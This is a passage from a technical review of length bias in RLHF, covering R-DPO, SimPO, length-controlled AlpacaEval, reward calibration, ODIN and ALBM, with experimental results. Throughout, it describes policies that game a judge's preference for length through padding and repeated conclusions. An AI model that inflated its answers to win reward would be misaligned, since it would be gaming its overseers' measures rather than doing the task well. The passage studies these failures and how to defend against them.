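GPT-4 then compared the policies' answers to 256 prompts with the preferred answers in the data. The length term raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues still include this paper and the one by Singhal and colleagues among the five works, out of 30 surveyed, in which quality fell in at least one setting.

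A larger KL penalty also shortens answers, so Park and colleagues compared R-DPO with plain DPO at equal length, using a light KL penalty for R-DPO and a heavy one (β = 0.5) for plain DPO. R-DPO's win rate was close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on summaries. R-DPO's length penalty restricts only length, while a heavy KL penalty also limits every other change, including the useful ones.

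On dialogue, plain DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, and further training only made the answers longer and moved the policy further from its starting point. R-DPO improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly learns length, a feature that GPT-4 overrates, and then fails to learn subtler ones.

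The penalty did not remove the link between length and reward. Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward of several trained policies, with and without the length term. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the preference data, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the answers the policies wrote themselves.

The effect was also much smaller with another model and data set. When Phi-2 was trained on LLM-labelled preference pairs, plain DPO increased average length from 252 tokens to 276, and R-DPO increased it to 269. Their MT-Bench scores were almost identical (6.48 and 6.50).

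### Dividing by length

The reward that DPO implies is a sum over tokens, so its magnitude grows with length. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm adds one negative term per token. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token answer has a log-probability of −100 and a 300-token answer −300. If a training method used this sum as the reward and annotators had preferred the 300-token answer, the policy would have to close a 200-point gap to rank the answers correctly, and it could do so by inflating the probability of long text.

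DPO measures each answer against the starting policy, so every answer begins at zero and long answers don't start at a disadvantage. But small changes per token still add up over the length of an answer. If training makes each token in a certain style more likely by 0.02 on the log scale, a 100-token answer gains 2 and a 300-token answer gains 6.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average:

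r(x,y) = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

loss = −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − γ )

In this formula, β only sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other answer's. The formula does not include the starting policy, so SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues report that the policies stayed fairly close to their starting points anyway, but warn that reward hacking is possible without the penalty.

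Removing the division and keeping the rest led the policies to produce long, repetitive text. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate (how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's, after a regression has removed the effect of length) fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another. CPO, an older method that uses the undivided sum, nearly doubled the length of the second model's answers.

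Meng and colleagues' own measurements don't support the claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that dividing by length "naturally prevents length bias". The table shows how much longer the average AlpacaEval 2 answer was than the starting policy's, along with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Starting policy | Growth, DPO | Growth, R-DPO | Growth, SimPO | GSM8K at start | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, R-DPO | GSM8K, SimPO |
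|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +62% | +46% | +104% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 18.1% | 22.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | +8% | +6% | +31% | 40.5% | 40.3% | 37.0% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3-Base | +46% | +41% | +66% | 46.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −2% | −3% | −5% | 68.7% | 49.8% | 43.9% | 50.7% |

SimPO lengthened answers more than DPO did in three of the four settings. SimPO divides by answer length, but it also drops the reference policy and adds a margin, so the division may not be the cause. Without the division, answers were even longer in three of four comparisons, typically by about a quarter, and 6% shorter in the fourth.

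Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO exploits length very little, because its length-controlled win rate is higher than its raw win rate. The length-controlled rate was higher in three settings, but on Mistral-Instruct the raw rate was higher (34.8% against 32.1%). Win rates also measure the judge's votes rather than answer length, so a policy can win a length-controlled comparison while writing answers twice as long as before.

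Dividing by length removes the advantage of having more terms in the sum, but it doesn't change the preference data. If annotators tended to choose longer answers, training still raises the probability of continuing where a shorter answer would have stopped. Long answers may also contain more predictable text, which raises the average. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length. It was 0.82 without the division, 0.59 under DPO and 0.34 under SimPO, about the same as for the starting policy. They caution that this correlation doesn't predict how long a policy's answers will be, since DPO had a higher correlation than SimPO but often produced shorter answers.

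On Mistral-Base, where the preferred answers in the data were much longer than the rejected ones, adding the division to ordinary DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost as high as SimPO's. On Mistral-Instruct, where preferred and rejected answers were about equally long, it lowered the rate from 26.8% to 21.7%. The division seems to have removed something useful when there was little length bias to correct.

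Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) point out in *RainbowPO* that dividing the reward by answer length is equivalent to subtracting a per-token penalty that may vary with the prompt. For an answer of n tokens with implicit reward r, r/n equals r − αn when α = r(n − 1)/n², which is roughly r/n for a long answer. The penalty per token therefore depends on the reward and has no connection to how much the question requires. If r is negative, so is α, and the division favours longer answers.

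### One price for every prompt

A fixed penalty per token is right only if the judge over-rewards length at the same rate everywhere. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the longer of two equally good answers, with β = 0.05 and a penalty of 0.002 per token. If the longer answer has 100 extra tokens, the penalty cancels the bias exactly. If it has 25, a bias of 0.15 remains and the optimal policy favours the longer answer by 20 to 1. If it has 300, the penalty exceeds the bias by 0.4, and the odds against the longer answer are about 3,000 to 1. If the 0.2 reflected useful content, the penalty would push the policy towards the worse answer in all three cases.

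The correlation between length and reward can even change sign with the task. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on judgements of harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, perhaps because a refusal is short and usually safe. PPO did not lengthen answers under that reward. A length penalty there would strengthen the judge's existing preference for short refusals. Singhal and colleagues had to choose target lengths by hand for each dataset, and later corrections fit the penalty to the judge's scores or let it depend on the prompt.

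A length penalty does more harm when a policy works through a problem before answering. Suppose 7,500 tokens of extra working raise the chance of solving a hard problem from 20% to 60%, and a correct answer earns 1 point. The working adds 0.4 points to the expected reward, but a penalty of 0.002 points per token would subtract 15. A penalty low enough to make the working worthwhile would barely discourage 100 tokens of padding in a chat reply.

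On GSM8K, which gives some indirect evidence, R-DPO scored 3 to 6 points below plain DPO in three of the four settings and 0.6 points above it in the other. Most of the drop on Llama-3-Instruct came from preference training itself, since plain DPO had already lowered the score by 19 points. By contrast, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a different training loss, which separates the preference for verbosity from the rest of the answer's likelihood, made answers 10–40% shorter and improved their quality, especially in reasoning.

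None of these experiments trained a model to write thousands of tokens of reasoning with a length penalty applied throughout, so they can't show how much a fixed penalty would reduce accuracy in that setting.

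## Can the length and style part of a score be estimated and subtracted?

A fixed length penalty requires a developer to choose how much to deduct per token. Researchers have also tried to estimate this amount from the judge's scores. They collect many scored answers, fit a line or curve that predicts the score from length alone, and subtract the prediction from each score. They first used this method to correct benchmarks and later applied it to rewards.

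### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval ranks chat models on 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction, and a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, which tends to rise when a model writes more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

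P(model wins) = logistic( a + c·tanh(d/s) + k·h )

Here, a is the model's advantage at equal length, d is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of d across instructions, and c is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 extra words to 1,000 matters less than going from 0 to 500. In the last term, h is the difficulty of the instruction, which Dubois and colleagues estimate once from all models together, and k is its effect on this model. To correct the win rate, they set d to zero, recompute the probability for every instruction and average the results.

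Suppose the judge gives a model a 60% chance of beating the baseline on an instruction with h = 0, where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and c is 0.8. A 60% chance is 0.41 on the logistic scale, and the length term contributes 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. Subtracting the length term leaves −0.20, which is a 45% chance at equal length.

A developer could cheat this correction by shortening the answers on which the model does badly. The regression would then attribute those losses to length, and the correction would restore the lost wins. To discourage this, Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on c, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model itself.

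The correction was tested by telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, standard | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, standard | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
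| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and fairly well for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude's corrected win rate still varied by 12 points, compared with 15 before. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07). The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which is consistent with the suspicion that some of them had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

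Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to its crowd votes. Its regression includes length and also formatting variables, such as the number of headings, lists and bold phrases.

An average win rate can still be accurate if the adjustment for length and style is too large on some prompts and too small on others, but an adjustment to a policy's reward has to be accurate for each prompt.

### A smooth curve subtracted from the reward

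Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, applied the idea to reward models without retraining them. They assumed that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

r(x,y) = r*(x,y) + b(|y|)

The procedure estimates b, the part of the score predicted by length, from the average score of answers at each length. To find b at 800 characters, for example, it fits a short straight line through the scored answers closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight. It repeats this at every length to produce a curve, then fits again with less weight on answers far from that curve. The calibrated reward is the original score minus the curve's value at the answer's length. Fitting about 300,000 scored answers takes 30 seconds on one processor.

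Unlike a fixed penalty, the method lets the penalty per token vary with length. It assumes that there are enough answers at every length, that the bias changes gradually with length, and that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. The last assumption is the most demanding.

If longer answers are better on average, the curve includes some of their quality. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to any answer with an extra paragraph, and the paragraph adds 0.6 of real quality in half of those answers and nothing in the other half. Longer answers then score 0.5 higher on average, so calibration subtracts 0.5. An answer with a useful paragraph ends up 0.3 ahead of the shorter answer instead of 0.6, and one with a useless paragraph ends up 0.3 behind instead of level. An answer whose paragraph adds 0.2 of quality ends up 0.1 behind, although it is better.

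Huang and colleagues tested calibration on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers to a prompt. The average score of 33 reward models rose by 3.11 points, with the largest gains for models that favoured length most. They fit the calibration curve without labels, but on the same 5,970 answers they used for testing.

In a second experiment, they used reward models to rank 184 language models on AlpacaEval, and calibration brought the rankings closer to those of GPT-4 and human voters. To train policies, they drew five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, calibrated the scores, and used the resulting preferences for DPO. The length-controlled win rate improved in all four combinations of policy and reward model. Since DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, this experiment doesn't show whether a curve fitted to the starting policy's answers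 remains accurate after the policy changes. The same fitting procedure worked for markdown features and for GPT-4 as a judge.

### Fitting the curve while the reward model trains

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, used a fitted curve to retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages. First, they train an ordinary reward model on preference pairs and let it acquire a length bias. Then they train a small neural network that receives only the answer's length and tries to predict the reward model's score. Its training loss is

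−|ρ(r, r̂)|

where r is the reward model's score, r̂ is the small network's prediction, and ρ is the correlation between them across a batch of answers. Minimizing this loss gives the network the shape of the length effect. It doesn't fix the size of the effect, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so the curve cannot simply be subtracted from the score.

In the third stage, Zhao and colleagues retrain the reward model, adding |ρ(r, r̂)| to the usual Bradley–Terry loss to penalize scores that length can predict. They switch between training the reward model and refitting the small network every eight steps, so the curve continues to fit the bias as it shrinks or changes shape.

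The score rose steeply with length among short answers, flattened among longer ones, and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would therefore correct too little for short answers and too much for long ones.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on 30,000 dialogue pairs. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. FiMi-RM was less accurate than the uncorrected model on those pairs, more accurate on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy came from favouring length. This may also explain why accuracy dropped when Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference pairs. The figures can't show how much of the loss came from pairs in which the longer answer really was better.

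They also tested the corrected judge with best-of-8 selection and with DPO on 8,000 pairs that the judge relabelled. They report higher length-controlled win rates and shorter answers than with the uncorrected judge. Like Huang and colleagues' tests of their calibration, these did not include a long training run in which the policy could learn to produce answers outside the fitted curve.

### A length direction inside the reward model

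A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. Fein and colleagues (2026) look for the length bias in this representation by training a linear probe, a simple model that predicts an answer's length from its representation. The probe yields a direction, the combination of numbers that changes as answers grow longer. They then subtract that direction's contribution from the score. Lamparth and colleagues describe and re-test this method.

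In its simplest form, with h for the representation, w for the score's weights and v for the length direction (scaled to length one), the correction is

r′ = w·h − (w·v)(v·h)

The number w·v measures how much the score relies on the length direction, and v·h measures how far this answer lies along it. This approach could in principle find a bias that depends on more than word count, and it doesn't require fitting a curve of score against length. It assumes that a single direction captures the bias and that quality lies in other directions.

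A representation with two numbers shows what happens when the second assumption fails. The first number measures useful content and the second measures padding, with score weights of 1 and 0.2. Longer answers usually contain more of both, so the probe may find a direction that mixes them, such as 0.6 for content and 0.8 for padding. Then w·v is 0.76, and the corrected weights are 0.54 for content and −0.41 for padding. The correction cuts the reward for content nearly in half and turns a small reward for padding into a larger penalty.

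### When the pooled slope is wrong for every prompt

The pooled correlation between score and length uses answers to all prompts together. The within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training a policy. Huang and colleagues' curve comes from pooled data, and so do Zhao and colleagues' correlations, since a training batch mixes answers to different prompts. The table shows how a pooled estimate can miss a bias or find one that isn't there.

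| Prompt | Answer length in tokens | Score, missed bias | Score, false bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 0.67 | 2 |
| B | 250 | 1.67 | 2 |

In the missed-bias column, the longer answer scores one point higher than the shorter one on both prompts. But prompt B has longer answers and lower scores overall, so the best straight line through all four points is flat. Subtracting a flat line leaves the one-point gaps in place. The policy would learn just as quickly to write longer answers, and an audit of the pooled correlation would find no length bias.

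In the false-bias column, length does not affect the score within either prompt. Prompt B gets higher scores and longer answers, perhaps because models answer that question well and at length. The pooled slope is 0.006 points per token, so calibration subtracts 0.3 more from the longer answer than from the shorter one on each prompt. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy would then favour the shorter answer by about 400 to 1, although the original judge scored the two equally.

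A developer can avoid both errors by subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the line. This gives a slope of 0.02 in the missed-bias column and zero in the false-bias column. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a centred adjustment of this kind because raising every score for one prompt by the same amount changes neither the adjustment nor the optimal policy. The method requires several answers to each prompt, which GRPO and best-of-N already produce. It also can't show whether a longer answer to the same prompt scored higher because of padding or because it was better.

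### A re-test on newer reward models

Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections (Huang and colleagues' curve and the length direction) on five reward models, four of which were recent leading models. They chose answers with best-of-N selection and measured the results on AlpacaEval and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average absolute pooled correlation between score and length, the usual measure of length bias, from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four recent reward models ended with a negative correlation, meaning they favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before calibration. On GSM8K, all five models ended with a positive within-prompt correlation, which was larger than before for the four recent ones.

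The false-bias example offers one explanation for AlpacaEval. If length and score rise together mostly because of differences between prompts, the curve subtracts too much when applied to a single prompt. On maths problems, the pooled slope may instead be negative, because hard problems tend to have longer solutions and lower scores. Subtracting it would then give longer answers a bonus.

The age of the models may also matter. Fein and colleagues found that some leading reward models favoured shorter answers, which made them less likely to choose a correct long maths solution over an incorrect short one. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to developers balancing answer lengths in the training data. A correction that worked on Huang and colleagues' 33 models may therefore push a newer model further in the wrong direction.

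With the calibrated scores, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell for two of the reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points for one model. Subtracting the length direction did better, and still improved the answers for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and Fein worked on both the method and the re-test, so this result needs independent confirmation. Subtracting the length direction moves the within-prompt correlation towards zero by design, which may explain why it did better than a pooled curve.

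The estimated slope also depends on which answers are used for the fit, because a curved relationship has different slopes at different points. Lamparth and colleagues showed this in a simulation in which a cue had both a linear and a squared effect on the judge's score, and answers with more of the cue tended to be slightly better. They kept the judge, starting policy and fitting method the same and changed only the audit set. When the audit set had the same average amount of the cue as the starting policy's answers, the fitted slope was 1.0, and subtracting it lowered true quality by 0.10. When the audit set averaged 1.5 standard deviations less of the cue, the fitted slope was −1.4, so subtracting it rewarded the cue, and true quality rose by 0.14. A curve fitted to human-written answers may therefore be wrong for a policy that writes at different lengths.

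### Four strengths of correction in one training experiment

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) subtracted length effects from the reward while training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy for up to a few hundred steps. Their judge was a critic, the network that PPO normally uses to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will eventually receive. They trained it on about 560,000 attempts at maths problems that a program had marked right or wrong, then froze it and used its prediction at the end of an answer as the reward.

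This critic tended to give shorter answers higher scores, with a correlation of −0.43 between score and length among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome. But most of the pooled trend reflected quality. From the shortest tenth of answers to the longest, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.13, and the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 14%. If Li and colleagues had subtracted a fitted pooled curve, the scores would have lost almost all the information that very long attempts usually fail.

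They therefore estimated the length effect separately for correct and incorrect answers. They sorted answers into ten length groups and, in each group, measured how far the average correct answer scored above or below the average for all correct answers. They did the same for incorrect answers and used the mean of the two differences as b(length). Estimating b(length) for the reward they finally adopted required 512 answers with verified outcomes.

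The method only slightly reduced the probability that the critic scored a correct answer above an incorrect one, from 95.9% to 94.1%. But score changed with length at different rates in the two groups, so a single curve couldn't fit both. After the subtraction, the correlation between score and length weakened from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct answers. Among incorrect answers it reversed, from −0.32 to +0.22, so longer incorrect answers now tended to score higher than shorter ones.

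Li and colleagues then trained four policies on scores with different amounts of correction. One had none, two applied the curve up to a certain length and held it constant from there, and one applied the whole curve. They measured each correction's strength as the spread of the subtracted amount among eight answers to the same problem, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect answers. So a strength of 56% doesn't mean that 44% of the bias was left. The accuracy columns show the share of correct attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a maths competition.

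| Correction strength | Training steps | Change in answer length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy shortened its answers, as expected from the critic's bias. With the full curve as the correction, it lengthened them by about a third, and by the end 97% of its answers hit the 5,120-token limit. The training runs differed in length, so these changes show the direction of the drift better than its speed.

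A correction strength between 16% and 34% might have kept the length steady, but the results don't suggest that it would have solved the problem. The starting policy scored 21.2%, and only the policy with the 16% correction finished above it, by less than a point. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, a difference that small is within noise. The highest accuracy in the table, 29.2%, was above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained on verified outcomes, but the policy that reached it lost 13 points by the end of the run.

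As accuracy fell in the run with the full curve, the average number of times an answer stated its conclusion rose from 1.8 at the start to 68 near the end, and 91% of answers never finished their working. The number of repeated conclusions tracked the fall in accuracy more closely than length did. The critic's average score stayed close to the true success rate throughout, so monitoring the reward wouldn't have revealed the problem.

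These runs probably overstate how fast the same error would grow in ordinary RLHF, because they had no KL penalty to slow the drift in either direction. The experiment also covers one small model on maths problems, where more working can help.

### A pass mark in place of a score

Li and colleagues prefer to turn the corrected score into a pass or a fail:

reward = 1 if v − b(length) > τ, and 0 otherwise

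Here v is the critic's score and τ is the pass mark. They set τ at 0.5215 so that the share of answers that passed matched the share that were correct, which was 53.5% in the sample of 512. At this mark, the reward agreed with the verified outcome on 93.4% of the sample.

With a pass mark, an error left in b changes the reward only for answers near the mark. Suppose extra length still adds 0.05 to the corrected score. An answer at 0.70 already passes and an answer at 0.40 still fails, so neither gains from the extra words. If the corrected score itself were the reward, every answer would gain 0.05. But with the pass mark, the reward for an answer at 0.50 rises from 0 to 1, so the incentive to add length is much larger for answers just below the mark.

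In three training runs of 310 to 378 steps, answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value. After 300 steps, one of these policies averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained on verified outcomes and 40.0% for their common starting point. The two trained policies scored similarly, but neither had improved much, so this is limited evidence that the reward is as good as verified outcomes. The three runs, which used a pass mark, also had a lower peak on AIME 2026, averaging 25.7% compared with 29.2% for the continuous score with the full curve and no pass mark.

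The pass mark didn't work without the length correction. In a run with a mark of 0.6 and nothing subtracted, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. Even with both the pass mark and the correction, the reward became more lenient as the policy changed. The share of answers that passed exceeded the share that were correct by up to one point at the start and by about five points after 300 steps. Li and colleagues found that the critic still ranked answers as well as before, so the pass mark had become too low for the new policy. Refitting the mark during training would require newly verified answers.

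For essays or advice, which no program can check, the separate estimates and the pass mark would both have to come from human judgements. A pass mark would also give every acceptable essay the same reward, so training would not push the policy to turn adequate essays into good ones.

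## Can a reward model keep length apart from quality?

A fitted curve corrects a reward model that has already learned to favour length. Researchers have also built reward models that learn the length preference in a separate component during training. Developers can then drop that component or control its weight before policy optimization.

### A small model that absorbs the length preference

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together on the same preference pairs. The main expert was a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the bias expert had 560 million. Their product-of-experts method multiplies the two models' outputs. This is the same as adding them on a log scale, so training in effect fits the sum of the two scores to people's choices.

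Suppose the bias expert scores the longer answer in a pair 2 points higher, and the main expert scores both answers equally. The sum of their scores then predicts with 88% probability that people prefer the longer answer. If they did, the pair's weight in the main expert's update drops from 0.50 to 0.12. If they preferred the shorter answer, the weight rises to 0.88. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs that the bias expert gets wrong.

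Because the loss has no term for length, Shen and colleagues limited the bias expert so that it would learn length and little else. They gave it a higher learning rate than the main expert because small models with high learning rates tend to pick up simple patterns. They also added random noise to the vectors that represent its input tokens, which garbles an answer's meaning but leaves its length intact. They discarded the bias expert before PPO and used only the main expert's score as the reward.

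Shen and colleagues trained one policy on the bias expert's score alone to see what the expert had learned. Average answer length rose from 513 to 684, almost the same as under an ordinary reward model (689), so the bias expert had clearly learned to favour length. Its accuracy on preference pairs also rose with model size, from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. Counting words doesn't take billions of parameters, so a large bias expert probably learns something about content too, which would be lost when the expert is discarded.

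The table shows average answer lengths for three starting models on two sets of test prompts, both from data on helpful and harmless dialogue. The paper gives no unit, but training capped answers at 512 tokens, so the lengths are probably in characters.

| Starting model and prompts | Starting policy | Ordinary reward model | Product of experts | Amplification removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, set 1 | 502 | 513 | 507 | 55% |
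| LLaMA, set 1 | 468 | 503 | 485 | 51% |
| Alpaca, set 1 | 513 | 689 | 586 | 59% |
| BLOOMZ, set 2 | 494 | 517 | 501 | 70% |
| LLaMA, set 2 | 473 | 513 | 489 | 60% |
| Alpaca, set 2 | 532 | 721 | 617 | 55% |

The method removed 50% to 70% of the amplification, but for BLOOMZ there was very little to remove. On the reward model's evaluation data, the correlation between score and length fell much less, for example from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. Shen and colleagues say the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

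Judges also preferred the shorter answers. With Alpaca as the starting model and ties counted as half a win, the new policy beat the one trained on an ordinary reward model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by human annotators, 61.4% judged by AlpacaFarm, an automated evaluation tool, and 59.6% judged by GPT-4. It beat the starting policy by less (54.2% according to the annotators), so ordinary PPO may have made the answers slightly worse. The human comparison used a limited number of samples, and the paper reports no margins of error.

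### Two heads on one network

Running two language models during training takes extra memory, and handicaps are an indirect way to steer what a model learns. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses one network and widens its last layer into two heads, each of which outputs a number. The quality head q gives the score that the policy will later optimize, and the length head l is meant to absorb the effect of length. Three losses train the two heads.

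ranking loss = −log σ( q(x,y_w) + l(x,y_w) − q(x,y_l) − l(x,y_l) )

length loss = |ρ(q, n)| − ρ(l, n)

orthogonality loss = |W_q · W_l|

The ranking loss fits the sum of the two heads' scores to people's choices, as in a product of experts. In the length loss, n is the answer's length in tokens and ρ is the correlation across a training batch. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's score correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's score doesn't correlate with it at all. W_q and W_l are the weights that turn the network's internal representation into the two scores. The orthogonality loss pushes these weights towards right angles so that the heads use different parts of the representation.

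A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy the length and orthogonality losses while measuring nothing. Chen and colleagues prevent this by fixing the size of the weights in both the quality head and the length head. They add the three losses with equal emphasis and discard the length head after training.

The reward model was trained on 22,065 preference pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. On held-out pairs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

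The quality head still prefers longer answers despite this near-zero correlation. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the held-out pairs. The quality head agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, but on only 45.4% of the pairs in which they chose the shorter answer. It therefore picked the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. The preference probably remains because the length loss uses a pooled correlation, which can miss a bias within each prompt.

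The length loss also uses the Pearson correlation, which detects only straight-line relationships. Zhao and colleagues object that earlier corrections either ignore the shape of the length effect or assume it is linear. Chen and colleagues' rank correlations, which can also detect curves that keep rising, were close to zero as well. But both correlations could be near zero even if the score peaks at medium length and falls on both sides.

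### Quality at equal length

To keep the judge's own length bias out of the result, Chen and colleagues compared policies whose answers had the same average length. They trained many policies from Vicuna-7B, varying the learning rate, the KL penalty and other settings, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's own. Each policy received a win score:

win score = 50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / prompts

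They then plotted win score against average length for PPO and for ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the reward for the policy's most predictable answer. The upper edge of the points, called the Pareto front, shows the best score any run achieved at each length.

With both algorithms, ODIN's front was above the ordinary reward model's at every average length from 210 tokens up (the starting policy averaged 220). Each front used the best run at each length, which should have favoured the ordinary reward model because it had more runs. The extra ones used a length penalty or reward clipping, which caps very high and very low scores.

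In the tuned baselines, a larger KL penalty kept answers short but lowered the win score. Tightening PPO's limit on the size of each update gained about 2.5 points, but the benefit became erratic with reward clipping. A length penalty raised the front for both algorithms but left it below ODIN's. Chen and colleagues suggest that a length penalty can cancel only a linear effect, and that the relationship between reward and length shifts as the policy changes.

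Eight college students then compared ODIN's answers with those of policies trained on the ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Chen and colleagues matched the policies at average lengths of about 220, 238 and 265 tokens, with 60 prompts at each length. The students preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, by the widest margin at the longest. Scores on four standard benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly, so the method did not visibly harm general ability.

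A comparison at equal length shows that ODIN's answers were better for their size, but it doesn't show how much amplification the method removes.

### Putting length back where a question needs it

ODIN treats every prompt alike. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that a request to "explain like I'm five" calls for detail, whereas a question about what makes garlic spicy needs only a short answer. Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), also trains a quality head and a length head, with length and orthogonality losses like ODIN's. It adds a third head p that reads only the prompt and sets the weight of the length score:

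score = q(x,y) + p(x) · l(x,y)

The weight p sets how much length counts for each prompt. When p is zero, the score ignores length, as in ODIN, while a large p gives longer answers higher scores. The ranking loss trains p along with the other heads, so the prompts don't need labels. An additional loss trains the quality and length heads to rank the pairs separately. The extra heads increase the reward model's scoring time per answer by 0.75%.

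Bu and colleagues trained reward models on WebGPT's preference pairs, used each to train a Vicuna-7B policy with PPO, and had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. They split the pairs by whether people had preferred the shorter answer.

| Training | Reward model accuracy | Errors where people preferred the shorter answer | Errors on other pairs | Policy's answer length (tokens) | Win / tie / loss against ordinary |
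|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | – | – | – | 198 | 16 / 34 / 50% |
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 | – |
| Length-balanced pairs | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 | 25 / 30 / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 | 28 / 41 / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 | 37 / 35 / 28% |

Answers grew by 63 tokens under the ordinary reward model, 30 under ALBM and 8 under ODIN. ALBM removed about half of the growth and ODIN 87%, but only ALBM won more comparisons than it lost. Length-balanced pairs, the data correction that Singhal and colleagues had tried, made answers much shorter than they were at the start.

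The evidence for ALBM's advantage is weak. Every reported share in each half of the test is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests 50 prompts per half and 100 in total. If so, ALBM won 37 comparisons and lost 28, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in three. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

The accuracy gain also depended on the dataset and the base model. ALBM's reward model was more accurate than the ordinary one on a second set of dialogues (65.1% against 63.4%) but less accurate on technical questions from Stack (59.1% against 60.7%). It was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary one when Bu and colleagues built it from Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B. It was more accurate than ODIN and length balancing in all of these tests.

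To check that p responds to the kind of question, Bu and colleagues lengthened or shortened answers to Reddit questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. ALBM's sensitivity to length varied across the topics roughly as people's did, whereas the ordinary reward model was highly sensitive on all of them.

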